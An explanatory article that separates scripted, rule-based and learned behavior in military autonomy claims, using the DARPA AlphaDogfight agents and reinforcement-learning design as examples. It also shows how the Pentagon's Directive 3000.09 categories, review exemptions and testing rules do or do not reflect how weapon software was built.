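# Telling scripted, rule-based and learned behavior apart in military autonomy claims

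## What do "scripted", "rule-based" and "learned" mean in a weapon?

An aircraft, missile or drone that operates without a person at the controls needs software that turns sensor readings into actions, such as a turn, a change of speed or the release of a weapon. Engineers call this mapping from readings to actions the system's policy. Armed forces and manufacturers describe many such systems as "autonomous" or "AI-enabled". The same label may cover a system that more or less worked out its own tactics and one that follows conditions, or even a timetable, that a programmer entered before launch, though a reader may picture only the first kind.

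A system with *scripted* behavior follows a sequence of actions that people fixed in advance, by time or by waypoint (a set position along a route), whatever the opponent or the surroundings do. A system with *rule-based* behavior does react, but only through rules people wrote, of the form "if this, do that". *Learned* behavior comes from a model whose parameters were set by training on data or simulated trials, so no person wrote down which action goes with which situation.

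Scripted and rule-based systems differ in what they do. If the opponent turns left instead of right, a rule-based system may respond, but a scripted one will not. Rule-based and learned systems differ in how their software was made. A written rule and a trained model can produce the same turn at the same moment, and for many purposes the difference doesn't matter. It does matter when someone asks how the system will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

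### Five practice opponents

Simulated air combat offers a good worked example. In 2019 and 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the US military, sponsored a contest in which companies' programs fought simulated dogfights (close-range battles between fighter aircraft). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the simulator and built a range of practice opponents, or "agents". *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes these agents in order of increasing complexity.

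Zombie and Rosie are both scripted agents. Zombie, which the laboratory used to simulate a cruise missile, flies straight and level at a fixed speed. Agents this simple let engineers check that commands reached the simulator at the right rate. Rosie makes small changes of altitude and speed at set times. A program like Rosie needs little more than a clock and a list of changes, such as climbing 500 feet at 20 seconds and slowing by 30 knots at 45 seconds (the numbers are invented). It would follow the same list even if a fighter were closing in from behind.

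The list alone does not fly the aircraft, though. Rosie belongs to a group that the laboratory called basic agents, and these work through a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard piece of control engineering. The programmer supplies a set point, say an altitude of 20,000 feet. The controller repeatedly measures the error e, the gap between the set point and the actual value, and computes a correction u:

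u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·(de/dt)

The controller's three terms respond to the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change, and the constants K set how strongly. Even a scripted aircraft therefore reacts to its own drift, but it is still scripted because its set points come from a list that doesn't depend on the opponent.

Other basic agents do take the opponent into account. Their controller has three loops. The outer loop uses the relative positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to choose a speed and a change of heading that will bring the agent to its target. It has a handful of cases based on distance and angle, each with a fixed command that engineers tuned by hand until it performed acceptably. For example, if the target is more than 10 miles away at a relative angle under 60 degrees, the agent flies straight at it at full speed. The middle loop holds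 the set points for heading, altitude and speed, and the inner loop converts them into stick and throttle movements. This is about the simplest form of rule-based behavior. Anyone with the code can work out, before any flight, which command a given geometry will produce.

BUD FSM adds a choice of tactics. FSM stands for finite-state machine, a program with a fixed list of modes, or states, and written conditions for moving between them. DeMay and colleagues give the example of an agent that detects an opponent closing in from behind, selects a "flare" strategy and slows sharply so that the opponent overshoots. The agent carries out the strategy through the same set points that the basic agents use.

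*Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour*, by Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, describes an even smaller state machine for simulated opponents in pilot training. It has two states, Patrol and Approach. In Patrol, the aircraft flies back and forth between points a and b. When it detects a hostile aircraft, it switches to Approach and flies toward the contact. The state acts as a short memory. If the radar then lost the contact, the aircraft could have the same sensor readings as one that had never left Patrol and still act differently.

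Nobody wrote AlphaMav0 a list of tactics. Its policy came out of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and the laboratory used it to simulate an expert pilot where BUD FSM simulated a novice. Lockheed Martin's entry to the same contest shows more clearly how a trained policy produces an action. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe neural networks that receive a row of numbers 50 times per simulated second. The numbers give the aircraft's position, velocity and orientation, along with similar data for the opponent. The network returns four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. In between there is only arithmetic. In outline, with s for the inputs and a for the commands:

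h = max(0, W₁s + b₁)

a = W₂h + b₂

Training sets the parameters W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. In each of Lockheed Martin's flight-control networks, the middle layer h has 12,288 elements, so at least 49,000 weights connect it to the four commands. Nobody chose these weights individually, and none is labeled with a meaning such as "opponent behind".

### How training sets the parameters

Reinforcement learning starts from parameters that produce more or less random flying. The agent takes an action, the simulator returns the new situation and a reward, positive or negative, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Over many repetitions the policy moves toward the largest expected value of

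r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lockheed Martin's engineers set γ to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away then counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. A human choice of this sort affects the finished policy without appearing in it as a rule.

The reward itself is a larger choice. In the contest simulator an aircraft inflicted damage only while its opponent lay inside a cone 2 degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead. A randomly flying agent would almost never manage that, and without rewards there is nothing to learn from. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*: they add smaller, more frequent rewards for behavior that they expect to help. One of Lockheed Martin's added terms was a penalty for flying low:

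r = −4 · (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20)))

Here h is the height in feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost exactly −4 at 1,000, the height below which an aircraft lost the fight. The programmer of a rule-based agent would have written something like "below 1,300 feet, climb". The penalty applies only during training, and the trained agent has a set of weights that tends to keep the aircraft high but no line of code that is the altitude rule.

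DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behavior the designers did not intend, and that it can keep training from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They preferred *curriculum learning*, in which the agent first masters an easier task and then moves in stages toward the real one. Lockheed Martin's engineers used both methods. Their agent first fought opponents that were easy and had hand-written behavior. Once it won more than half its fights, they introduced harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent.

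In *self-play*, an agent trains against earlier versions of itself. The Johns Hopkins software stores past versions, whose parameters no longer change, and the newest version fights them. When the newest version wins often enough, the software adds a copy of it to the store and continues training. The software chooses stronger opponents more often, measuring skill with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. It still includes weaker opponents because variety helps prevent overfitting, where a policy does well against the opponents it trained on but badly against others.

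DeMay and colleagues write that AlphaMav0 developed by self-play "without human input". That fairly describes where the tactics came from, but people built the simulator and its scoring and designed the curriculum.

A model can learn behavior without a reward, as in imitation learning, where it adjusts its parameters to reproduce what an expert did. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, used 30 recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a pop-up attack in an F-16 simulator. In this maneuver the aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a ground target. Their best network accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the pilot's stick and throttle commands when it received full flight data. A nearly identical network accounted for 67 percent when it received only the quantities that instruments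 report directly. Target recognition usually relies on a related method, supervised learning, in which people label examples ("tank", "truck") and training fits the model to the labels.

### Policies computed by optimization

Some policies fit none of the three definitions. Engineers can write down a model of how the aircraft move and a payoff for each outcome, and have a computer calculate the best action under that model. One method, dynamic programming, assigns every situation s a value V(s):

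V(s) = maximum over actions a of ( r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) )

P(s′|s,a) is the modeled probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and the sum covers every situation that might follow. Once the computer has V, it can work out the best action in each situation. Engineers don't write those actions one by one, and they use no training data unless they estimate the probabilities from data. Pope and colleagues list optimization and dynamic programming among the older approaches to automated air combat, and note that many designers simplified the problem to get a nearly optimal answer in reasonable time.

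Reinforcement learning aims at the same maximum, but it estimates the answer from sampled trials instead of calculating it from a stated model. The two methods are closely related, and official descriptions do not always distinguish them. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system built around precomputed tables of this kind, but the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, attributes the system's risk models to machine learning.

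### The same words in other documents

The laboratory's own labels do not line up with the categories defined above:

| Agent | Laboratory's label | Category as defined above |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Rudimentary | Scripted |
| Rosie | Basic | Scripted |
| Basic agents with reactive logic | Basic | Rule-based |
| BUD FSM | Scripted | Rule-based |
| AlphaMav0 | Reinforcement learning | Learned |

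The laboratory calls BUD FSM "scripted" although it reacts to its opponent, and this usage is common among people who build combat simulations. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, apply "scripted" to anything that does not rely on machine learning, including if-then rules and finite-state machines. Their scripted agent compares the strength of the two sides, adopts an offensive or defensive posture and attacks enemies within range. Toubman and colleagues define a script as a set of if-then rules, and their method, "dynamic scripting", uses reinforcement learning to choose which rules go into it. A sentence such as "the drone flew a scripted attack" may therefore mean that the drone could not react at all, or only that it used no neural network. A description of what the drone did when its target moved might show which is meant.

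Official definitions of "AI" also vary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) counts both machine learning and "complex programming rules" as AI, and excludes automatic systems without complex rules from its scope. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued nine months earlier, contrasts conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand, with AI-enabled systems, which derive their logic from training data. BUD FSM could qualify as AI under the guidebook if its rules are complex enough, but it would be conventional under the manual. A UK Ministry of Defence policy paper counts rule engines and symbolic logic as AI, alongside machine learning.

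DARPA's vocabulary comes closest to the distinction this section needs. In announcing a research campaign, DARPA (2018) described a first wave of AI made of "handcrafted knowledge, or rule-based systems" and a second wave that builds statistical pattern recognizers from large amounts of data. It called the rule-based systems fragile and limited, and said the machine-learning systems offer few performance guarantees and don't explain their results. DARPA told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019) that tax preparation software was a successful example of handcrafted rules, and that the time and cost of writing the rules were the main obstacle to wider use. Learning has not replaced rule-writing, although the word "wave" suggests it has. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from Prabhakar's time as the agency's director, labels the two waves "handcrafted knowledge" and "statistical learning"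 and describes the first as still advancing.

### Three questions behind "autonomous"

"Autonomous" causes more trouble than "scripted" or "AI" because people use it to describe different things. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) separates three uses of the word: the relationship between the machine and its human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it automates. Scharre stresses that these vary independently. A land mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches and run without human intervention once someone has set them, but they pose very different risks.

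For judging a claim about a weapon, Scharre's "complexity" needs splitting further, since it mixes how the behavior was made with whether the behavior still changes. That leaves three questions to ask about any given function:

- How much does a human decide?
- How was the behavior made: by script, by rule, by training or by optimization?
- Does the policy still change while the system is in use?

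Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The mine attacks without a human deciding at that moment, yet nothing in it was learned. A neural network that marks possible targets on an operator's screen is learned, but the operator may still make every decision to fire.

People most often confuse whether a system's behavior was learned with whether it changes in use. A *frozen policy* is a learned policy that no longer changes once it is installed. *Online learning* is learning that continues while the system is in use. The FAA calls these "learned AI" and "learning AI", and avoids "offline" and "online" because readers may think they refer to an internet connection. The FAA makes this distinction because engineers can test a fixed version before anyone flies with it. If the system keeps changing, they cannot qualify every version, so they have to show that the learning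 process itself is safe, which the FAA treats as a research problem.

A frozen policy can still react to its opponents, turning one way against one and the other way against the next. An onlooker could easily call that adaptation, but the policy's parameters stay the same. Its behavior can also change from one month to the next without online learning, if the developer retrains the model on recorded flights and installs an update. Under the FAA's approach, each update counts as a new version and needs its own safety assurance.

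Online learning does not require a neural network. In experiments by Toubman and colleagues, experts wrote 18 rules, several of which offered alternative behavior for the same state. After each simulated fight, the program raised or lowered the weights of the rules it had used, depending on the result, which changed how likely they were to be selected for the next fight. Over runs of 50 fights, the policy changed while the text of the rules stayed the same. A person could therefore read every rule and still not know which ones would be active in the next encounter.

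### Hybrid systems

Most of the examples so far use only one kind of behavior, but real systems often use different kinds for different functions. A system in which some functions are learned and others are scripted or rule-based is a *hybrid*. For example, an imaginary attack drone flies to a search area along waypoints that its crew entered before launch, which is scripted. Over the area, a trained network examines the camera image and returns a label and a confidence score. A written rule then turns the drone toward the object if the score meets a threshold and the object is inside a permitted zone. A press release could call this drone AI-guided, and a skeptic could reply that it flies a pre-programmed route, and each would be right about part of the system.

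Published designs differ in which part is learned. In the design by Dantas and colleagues, simulated fighters run on a behavior tree, a hand-written hierarchy of checks and actions that the program works through in order of priority. The researchers replaced the node that handles engagement with enemy aircraft with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy chooses a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats, return to base, patrol and formation flying all stayed rule-based, and a higher-priority branch could take over from the learned one. Dantas and colleagues count it as an advantage that the system remains inspectable, but this applies only to the tree around the learned node, since the node is as opaque as any other trained network.

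Black and Darken reversed the arrangement. In their wargame, a learned "manager" picks one of 49 areas on the map as an objective for a group of units, and the units move and fight by written rules. Someone watching a unit advance and attack would see a single action, even though the choice of destination came from training and a programmer wrote the rules for the attack.

The statement "this system uses reinforcement learning" is correct for both designs, but readers can't tell from it which actions came from training. Scharre reports that guidance from a group of NATO countries recommended speaking of a system's autonomous functions instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous. Claims about learning should also refer to specific functions. The question "Is the drone's software learned?" often has no answer, but "Did training or a programmer set the condition under which it turns toward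 a target?" can usually be answered, at least by someone who has the code.

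## What do official autonomy categories reveal about how a system works?

The US military sorts its weapons by how much a human decides, and its labels reveal little about whether engineers wrote the software or trained it. The main policy is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive of the same number. In June 2026 a presidential order gave the department 90 days to update it. The department does not seem to have published a new text by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

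### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it needs no further input to attack. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

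All of these definitions depend on target selection, which the glossary defines as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. How a system flies doesn't affect its category. An uncrewed fighter could maneuver entirely on a policy trained by reinforcement learning and still be semi-autonomous, as long as a person chose its targets. If the same aircraft carried no weapons, the directive would not apply to it.

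The semi-autonomous category includes weapons with scripted, rule-based or learned behavior. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time its own shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. The definition therefore covers a missile that follows a scripted route of preset waypoints to a building its crew chose, a missile that uses hand-written rules to home in on a ship its crew chose, and a drone that uses a trained network to track a tank its pilot marked.

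Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows how much software a system in this category can use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate by themselves.

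The "autonomous" label reveals slightly more. If a weapon flies to stored coordinates and explodes, the person who entered the coordinates chose the target. To select a target for itself, a weapon has to react to something its sensors detect, which a pure script can't do. An autonomous weapon's targeting must therefore rest on rules, training or optimization, but the label doesn't specify which. The reaction may be so simple that a land mine arguably meets the definition, though the directive excludes mines by name.

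A weapon can also change category without any change to its software. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what the military intends them to do. It treats some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though the seeker, the sensor in the nose, locks on only after launch. They qualify because crews are supposed to follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in the seeker's view at that moment.

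The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defense company, seem to be a similar case. Just Security reports that they can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and that Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice, with what academic writers would call a human "in the loop". Both phrases correspond roughly to Pentagon categories and, like them, describe only the human's role.

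The glossary's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Image recognition software usually learns types. A drone sent to attack any tank of a given model it finds therefore counts as autonomous, whether it compares the image with a stored template or runs a trained network.

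According to a Just Security article, it is unclear how tightly bounded a group must be, though the examples suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The glossary excludes such classes outright. A more serious gap appears in the article's scenario, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm does search, its software decides which tanks those are.

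### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the department fields it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement.

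The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed installations or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

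The type of software a system uses has little effect on its official autonomy category. Suppose a company builds two versions of the software for a radar-hunting *loitering munition*, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The written version compares each incoming signal with a table of frequencies and pulse rates that engineers typed in, and dives if the signal matches an entry and comes from inside a permitted zone. The trained version feeds the same signal to a neural network trained on recordings of enemy radars, and dives if the network's score exceeds 0.9 and the signal comes from inside the zone.

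The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. An earlier approval does not cover the munition, and the company intends it to find radars without an operator, so it is not semi-autonomous. It defends neither a base nor a vehicle, and its warhead is lethal. Every answer on the chart is "no", so the munition goes to senior review. None of the answers required opening the software. Changing the munition's job changes the result, but changing its software does not:

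| Intended use | Category | Written version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches an area and attacks radars it finds | Autonomous | Senior review | Senior review |
| Shows possible radars to an operator, who picks one | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Exempt |
| Carries a jammer instead of a warhead and jams radars it finds | Autonomous | Exempt | Exempt |

Israel's Harpy drone and Russia's V2U fall in the same category, though about thirty years separate them. The Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

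The categories can contradict what a reader would expect from the word "autonomous". A munition with a short table of radar frequencies needs approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, but a drone with many trained networks does not if an operator selects each target. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the department has to document why the exemption applies.

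Before formal development, the officials who conduct a senior review must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The directive gives "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to consider. These officials should therefore know whether that logic is a table or a neural network, but the public category does not include this information.

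### Where the software does matter

The categories don't depend on how the software was developed, but some of the directive's other requirements do. For example, a modified version of a weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new review if its "system algorithms" differ so substantially from those of the approved weapon that the original approval no longer covers it. Changes to the mission, the environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures can also make a new review necessary.

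If the company replaced the munition's radar table with a neural network, it would struggle to argue that the algorithms were substantially the same. Retraining the network on new recordings is a harder case. An engineer could argue that the algorithm is identical because only the weights change, or that it is different because the weights determine which signals the munition attacks. The glossary defines neither "system algorithms" nor "substantially". The FAA's approach to civil aircraft is stricter, since it treats every update to a trained model as a new version. The rule also covers only weapons that already needed senior review, so a maker could replace hand-written target recognition with trained recognition in a semi-autonomous missile without a senior official's approval.

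The directive also sets extra requirements for weapons with "AI capabilities". Designers must use "robust AI" that can withstand spoofing and other attacks, and testers must confirm that it can. The AI must also be consistent with the department's ethical principles. One of these, traceability, requires the relevant staff to understand the technology and how developers made it, with data sources and methods that can be audited. Records of those sources and methods would usually show whether a behavior was learned.

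But the directive never defines AI. Its glossary spells out the abbreviation and, for "robust AI," refers readers to a separate strategy document. Yet the directive divides responsibility for testing between AI and non-AI parts. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees testable requirements for "all non-AI elements" of a weapon, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the AI. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of each weapon count as AI. The department's 2024 manual and 2025 testing guidebook don't settle this, because they disagree about how to classify complex hand-written rules.

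Documentation may be thin even for projects that everyone agrees use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 Pentagon AI projects and published the results in October 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo and are guidance, not rules, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey is a reason not to assume that an "AI-enabled" weapon comes with a full record of its training, though it doesn't show that any weapon violated the directive.

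The directive comes closest to describing learning in its section on testing. For systems with AI capabilities, testers must confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The mention of data suggests retraining, though the phrase could also describe loading new frequencies into a radar table. For every weapon that goes to senior review before fielding, whether or not it uses AI, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

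### States that a tester can list

The directive's rules for retesting use different terms, which suit some kinds of software much better than others. An *operating state* is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A *state transition matrix* describes which states a system can move between. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, can order separate tests of every new or revised state. A change to the matrix may require retesting the whole weapon.

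These terms fit a finite-state machine almost perfectly. Suppose a drone has three modes: Search, Attack and Return. It can break off an attack and fly home, but it can't go back to searching. Its matrix, with 1 for a permitted move and 0 for a forbidden one, has nine entries:

| From | To Search | To Attack | To Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 1 |

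If programmers add a fourth mode, Evade, the matrix grows to 16 entries. Testers can check each of the seven new entries and confirm that the old ones still hold.

Suppose a neural network decides when the drone moves from Search to Attack, and engineers retrain it on new images. The drone may now attack objects it ignored a month earlier, even though its three modes and the nine entries in its matrix are the same. Lowering a hand-written threshold would also leave the matrix unchanged, but unlike retraining, it involves an edited line of code, so another programmer could find the line and work out what it affects.

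Even if the definition's "vector reflecting the status of the system" were stretched to include a network's internal values, nobody could write out a matrix of the moves between all their possible combinations. A network like Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent has thousands of these values, and each can vary continuously.

Retrained networks still face some testing, because the directive requires appropriate tests after any change to a fielded system to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The tests must look for new states and "other relevant changes." How thorough they are depends largely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request cut that office's proposed funding by two-thirds.

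### Silence about individual weapons

The Pentagon does not say which weapons have been reviewed, which limits what outsiders can learn from the reviews. In September 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop "We cannot comment" on the review process for any particular weapon system (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department's position had not visibly changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

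This silence limits what anyone can conclude about the weapons now in service. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorize the use of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and notes that no reports contradict this, though the department has never said so directly. The directive is weak evidence for that inference because it sets up an approval process whose results the public does not see. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the update, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

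A published list of reviewed weapons would give only limited information about how they work. A listed weapon would be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense and outside the exemptions, but its targeting could run on anything from a table to a neural network. Other weapons might be missing because they are semi-autonomous or purely defensive, or because they have an earlier approval or a waiver. An observer would need the documents used in the review to learn how a weapon's software works.

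### The update that was due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, until September 3 to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version on August 13. Any new rules may be only partly public, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline.

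The memorandum justifies the annual reviews by citing the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". It thus treats the directive as a policy on AI, although the directive also covers weapons without AI. Unlike the directive, the memorandum defines AI, by reference to a federal statute. Adopting that definition would at least give the directive's extra requirements a stated scope. The memorandum orders no change to the weapon categories.

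The revision has prompted several proposals for changing the categories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to command software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande accept that the existing definition is about function, but argue that people apply it only to the drone or missile that strikes the target. In Ukraine, software already combines reports from many sensors, assigns tasks and tracks large numbers of drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software to soon select targets and order strikes without an operator.

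The concern is reasonable. A program could pick 50 vehicles from a live map and send one drone to each. Each drone would attack only the target it was given, so on its own it would look like a simple guided weapon, even though no person selected any of the vehicles. An official who looked only at the drones could miss this, and the program might seem exempt because the directive does not cover systems that are "not weapon systems". Bondar and Mande would classify any agent that can select and engage targets without a human operator as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or runs as command software.

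Bondar and Mande's proposal would extend the old test to more systems without changing it. The program that assigns the 50 drones would be an autonomous weapon whether it was a trained model or an ordinary sorting routine that sends each drone to the nearest vehicle. In places, they go further and suggest that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Taken literally, that could include a program that only sorts intelligence reports for an analyst.

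Their paper also uses "autonomy" in two ways. It calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. The second use describes the machine's capability. The Pentagon's definition requires none of these skills except finding and attacking a target, so a drone that flies a scripted search route can meet it.

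The Just Security article recommends smaller changes. It asks the Pentagon to explain how its definitions apply to current weapons, clarify "specific target group", and decide where "agentic warfare" belongs. The company Scale AI uses that last term for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. The article also warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Clearer categories would make "autonomous" harder to misuse but would not restrict how contractors use "learned".

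There is a good case for keeping learning out of the categories, since the definition has lasted well without it. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to weapons that select and engage targets without intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is the same. Between those dates, neural networks became the usual tool for recognizing objects in images, and the Pentagon did not need a new definition to deal with them. Before the 2023 update, Horowitz said that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, according to Breaking Defense. Another defense official, quoted in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), pointed out that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities".

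If the Pentagon had instead required senior review for weapons that use machine learning, the munition with the radar table would not have needed it, even though it attacks radars that no person picked. A company could have avoided review by writing rules instead of training a model, and officials would have had to decide whether the requirement covered policies computed by optimization. The method a weapon uses to choose its own targets is a poor criterion for deciding who must approve it. The method matters much more for deciding how to test the weapon, and the directive's provisions on testing rely on the term it leaves undefined.

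Congress may address the software more directly than the executive branch has. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", the Arms Control Association reports. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), apparently the Reed-Coons bill, names autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities separately, and so does not treat either as a kind of the other.

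A record of "logic" would differ between the two versions of the munition. The written version could log which table entry a signal had matched, while the trained version could log the signal, the score and the network version, but no matching entry. An investigator with both logs could quickly tell the versions apart. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no duty to publish such records, so outsiders would probably still know only the category.

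## What was learned and what was written by hand in AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights?

The most detailed public record of how combat software got its behavior probably comes from a simulated dogfighting contest and the flight tests that followed it. DARPA held the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for a larger program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), in which similar software then flew a real F-16. Two contestants, Lockheed Martin and Aurora Flight Sciences, later explained their designs, so readers can examine which parts engineers wrote. Much less is public about the software that flew the F-16.

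### Eight teams and one simulator

DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DeMay and colleagues, their approaches ranged from pure machine learning through hybrids to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Every agent flew the same simulated F-16, built on an open-source flight model.

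Each fight was one against one, with guns only, and lasted up to 300 seconds. Nobody pulled a trigger. An aircraft simply lost health for as long as it was inside its opponent's firing cone, at a rate per second of

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, from 500 to 3,000. An aircraft that started with a health of 1 would last 2.5 seconds at 2,000 feet but only one second at 500. The direction of the attack did not enter the formula, so a head-on shot scored as much as a shot from behind.

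Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that at the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled simply to fly. By January, pilots thought that some of what they saw resembled basic fighter maneuvers. The finals took place online in August 2020:

| Match | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semifinal | Lockheed Martin over PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
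| Semifinal | Heron Systems over Aurora | 17–2 |
| Final | Heron Systems over Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Human against machine | Heron Systems over an F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. His defeat is the best-known result of the contest, but it doesn't distinguish between the agents' designs. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* that Lockheed's agent was one of four that beat him 5–0. If those four were the semifinalists, as the format suggests, Aurora's mixture of methods beat him as completely as Heron's reinforcement learning did.

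The final ranking is slightly better evidence. Aviation Today lists Heron first, Lockheed second and Aurora third, so agents trained by reinforcement learning took the top two places. But the competitors included a university institute, several small companies and a very large defense contractor, and they differed in much more than their choice of method.

Other conditions limit what the scores show about real combat. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position and motion, without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this "perfect state information" unrealistic. Safety rules for training flights forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or shooting at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulator did not enforce these rules, and both sides routinely broke them. Banger argued that years of flying under the rules had built habits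 that the agent could exploit.

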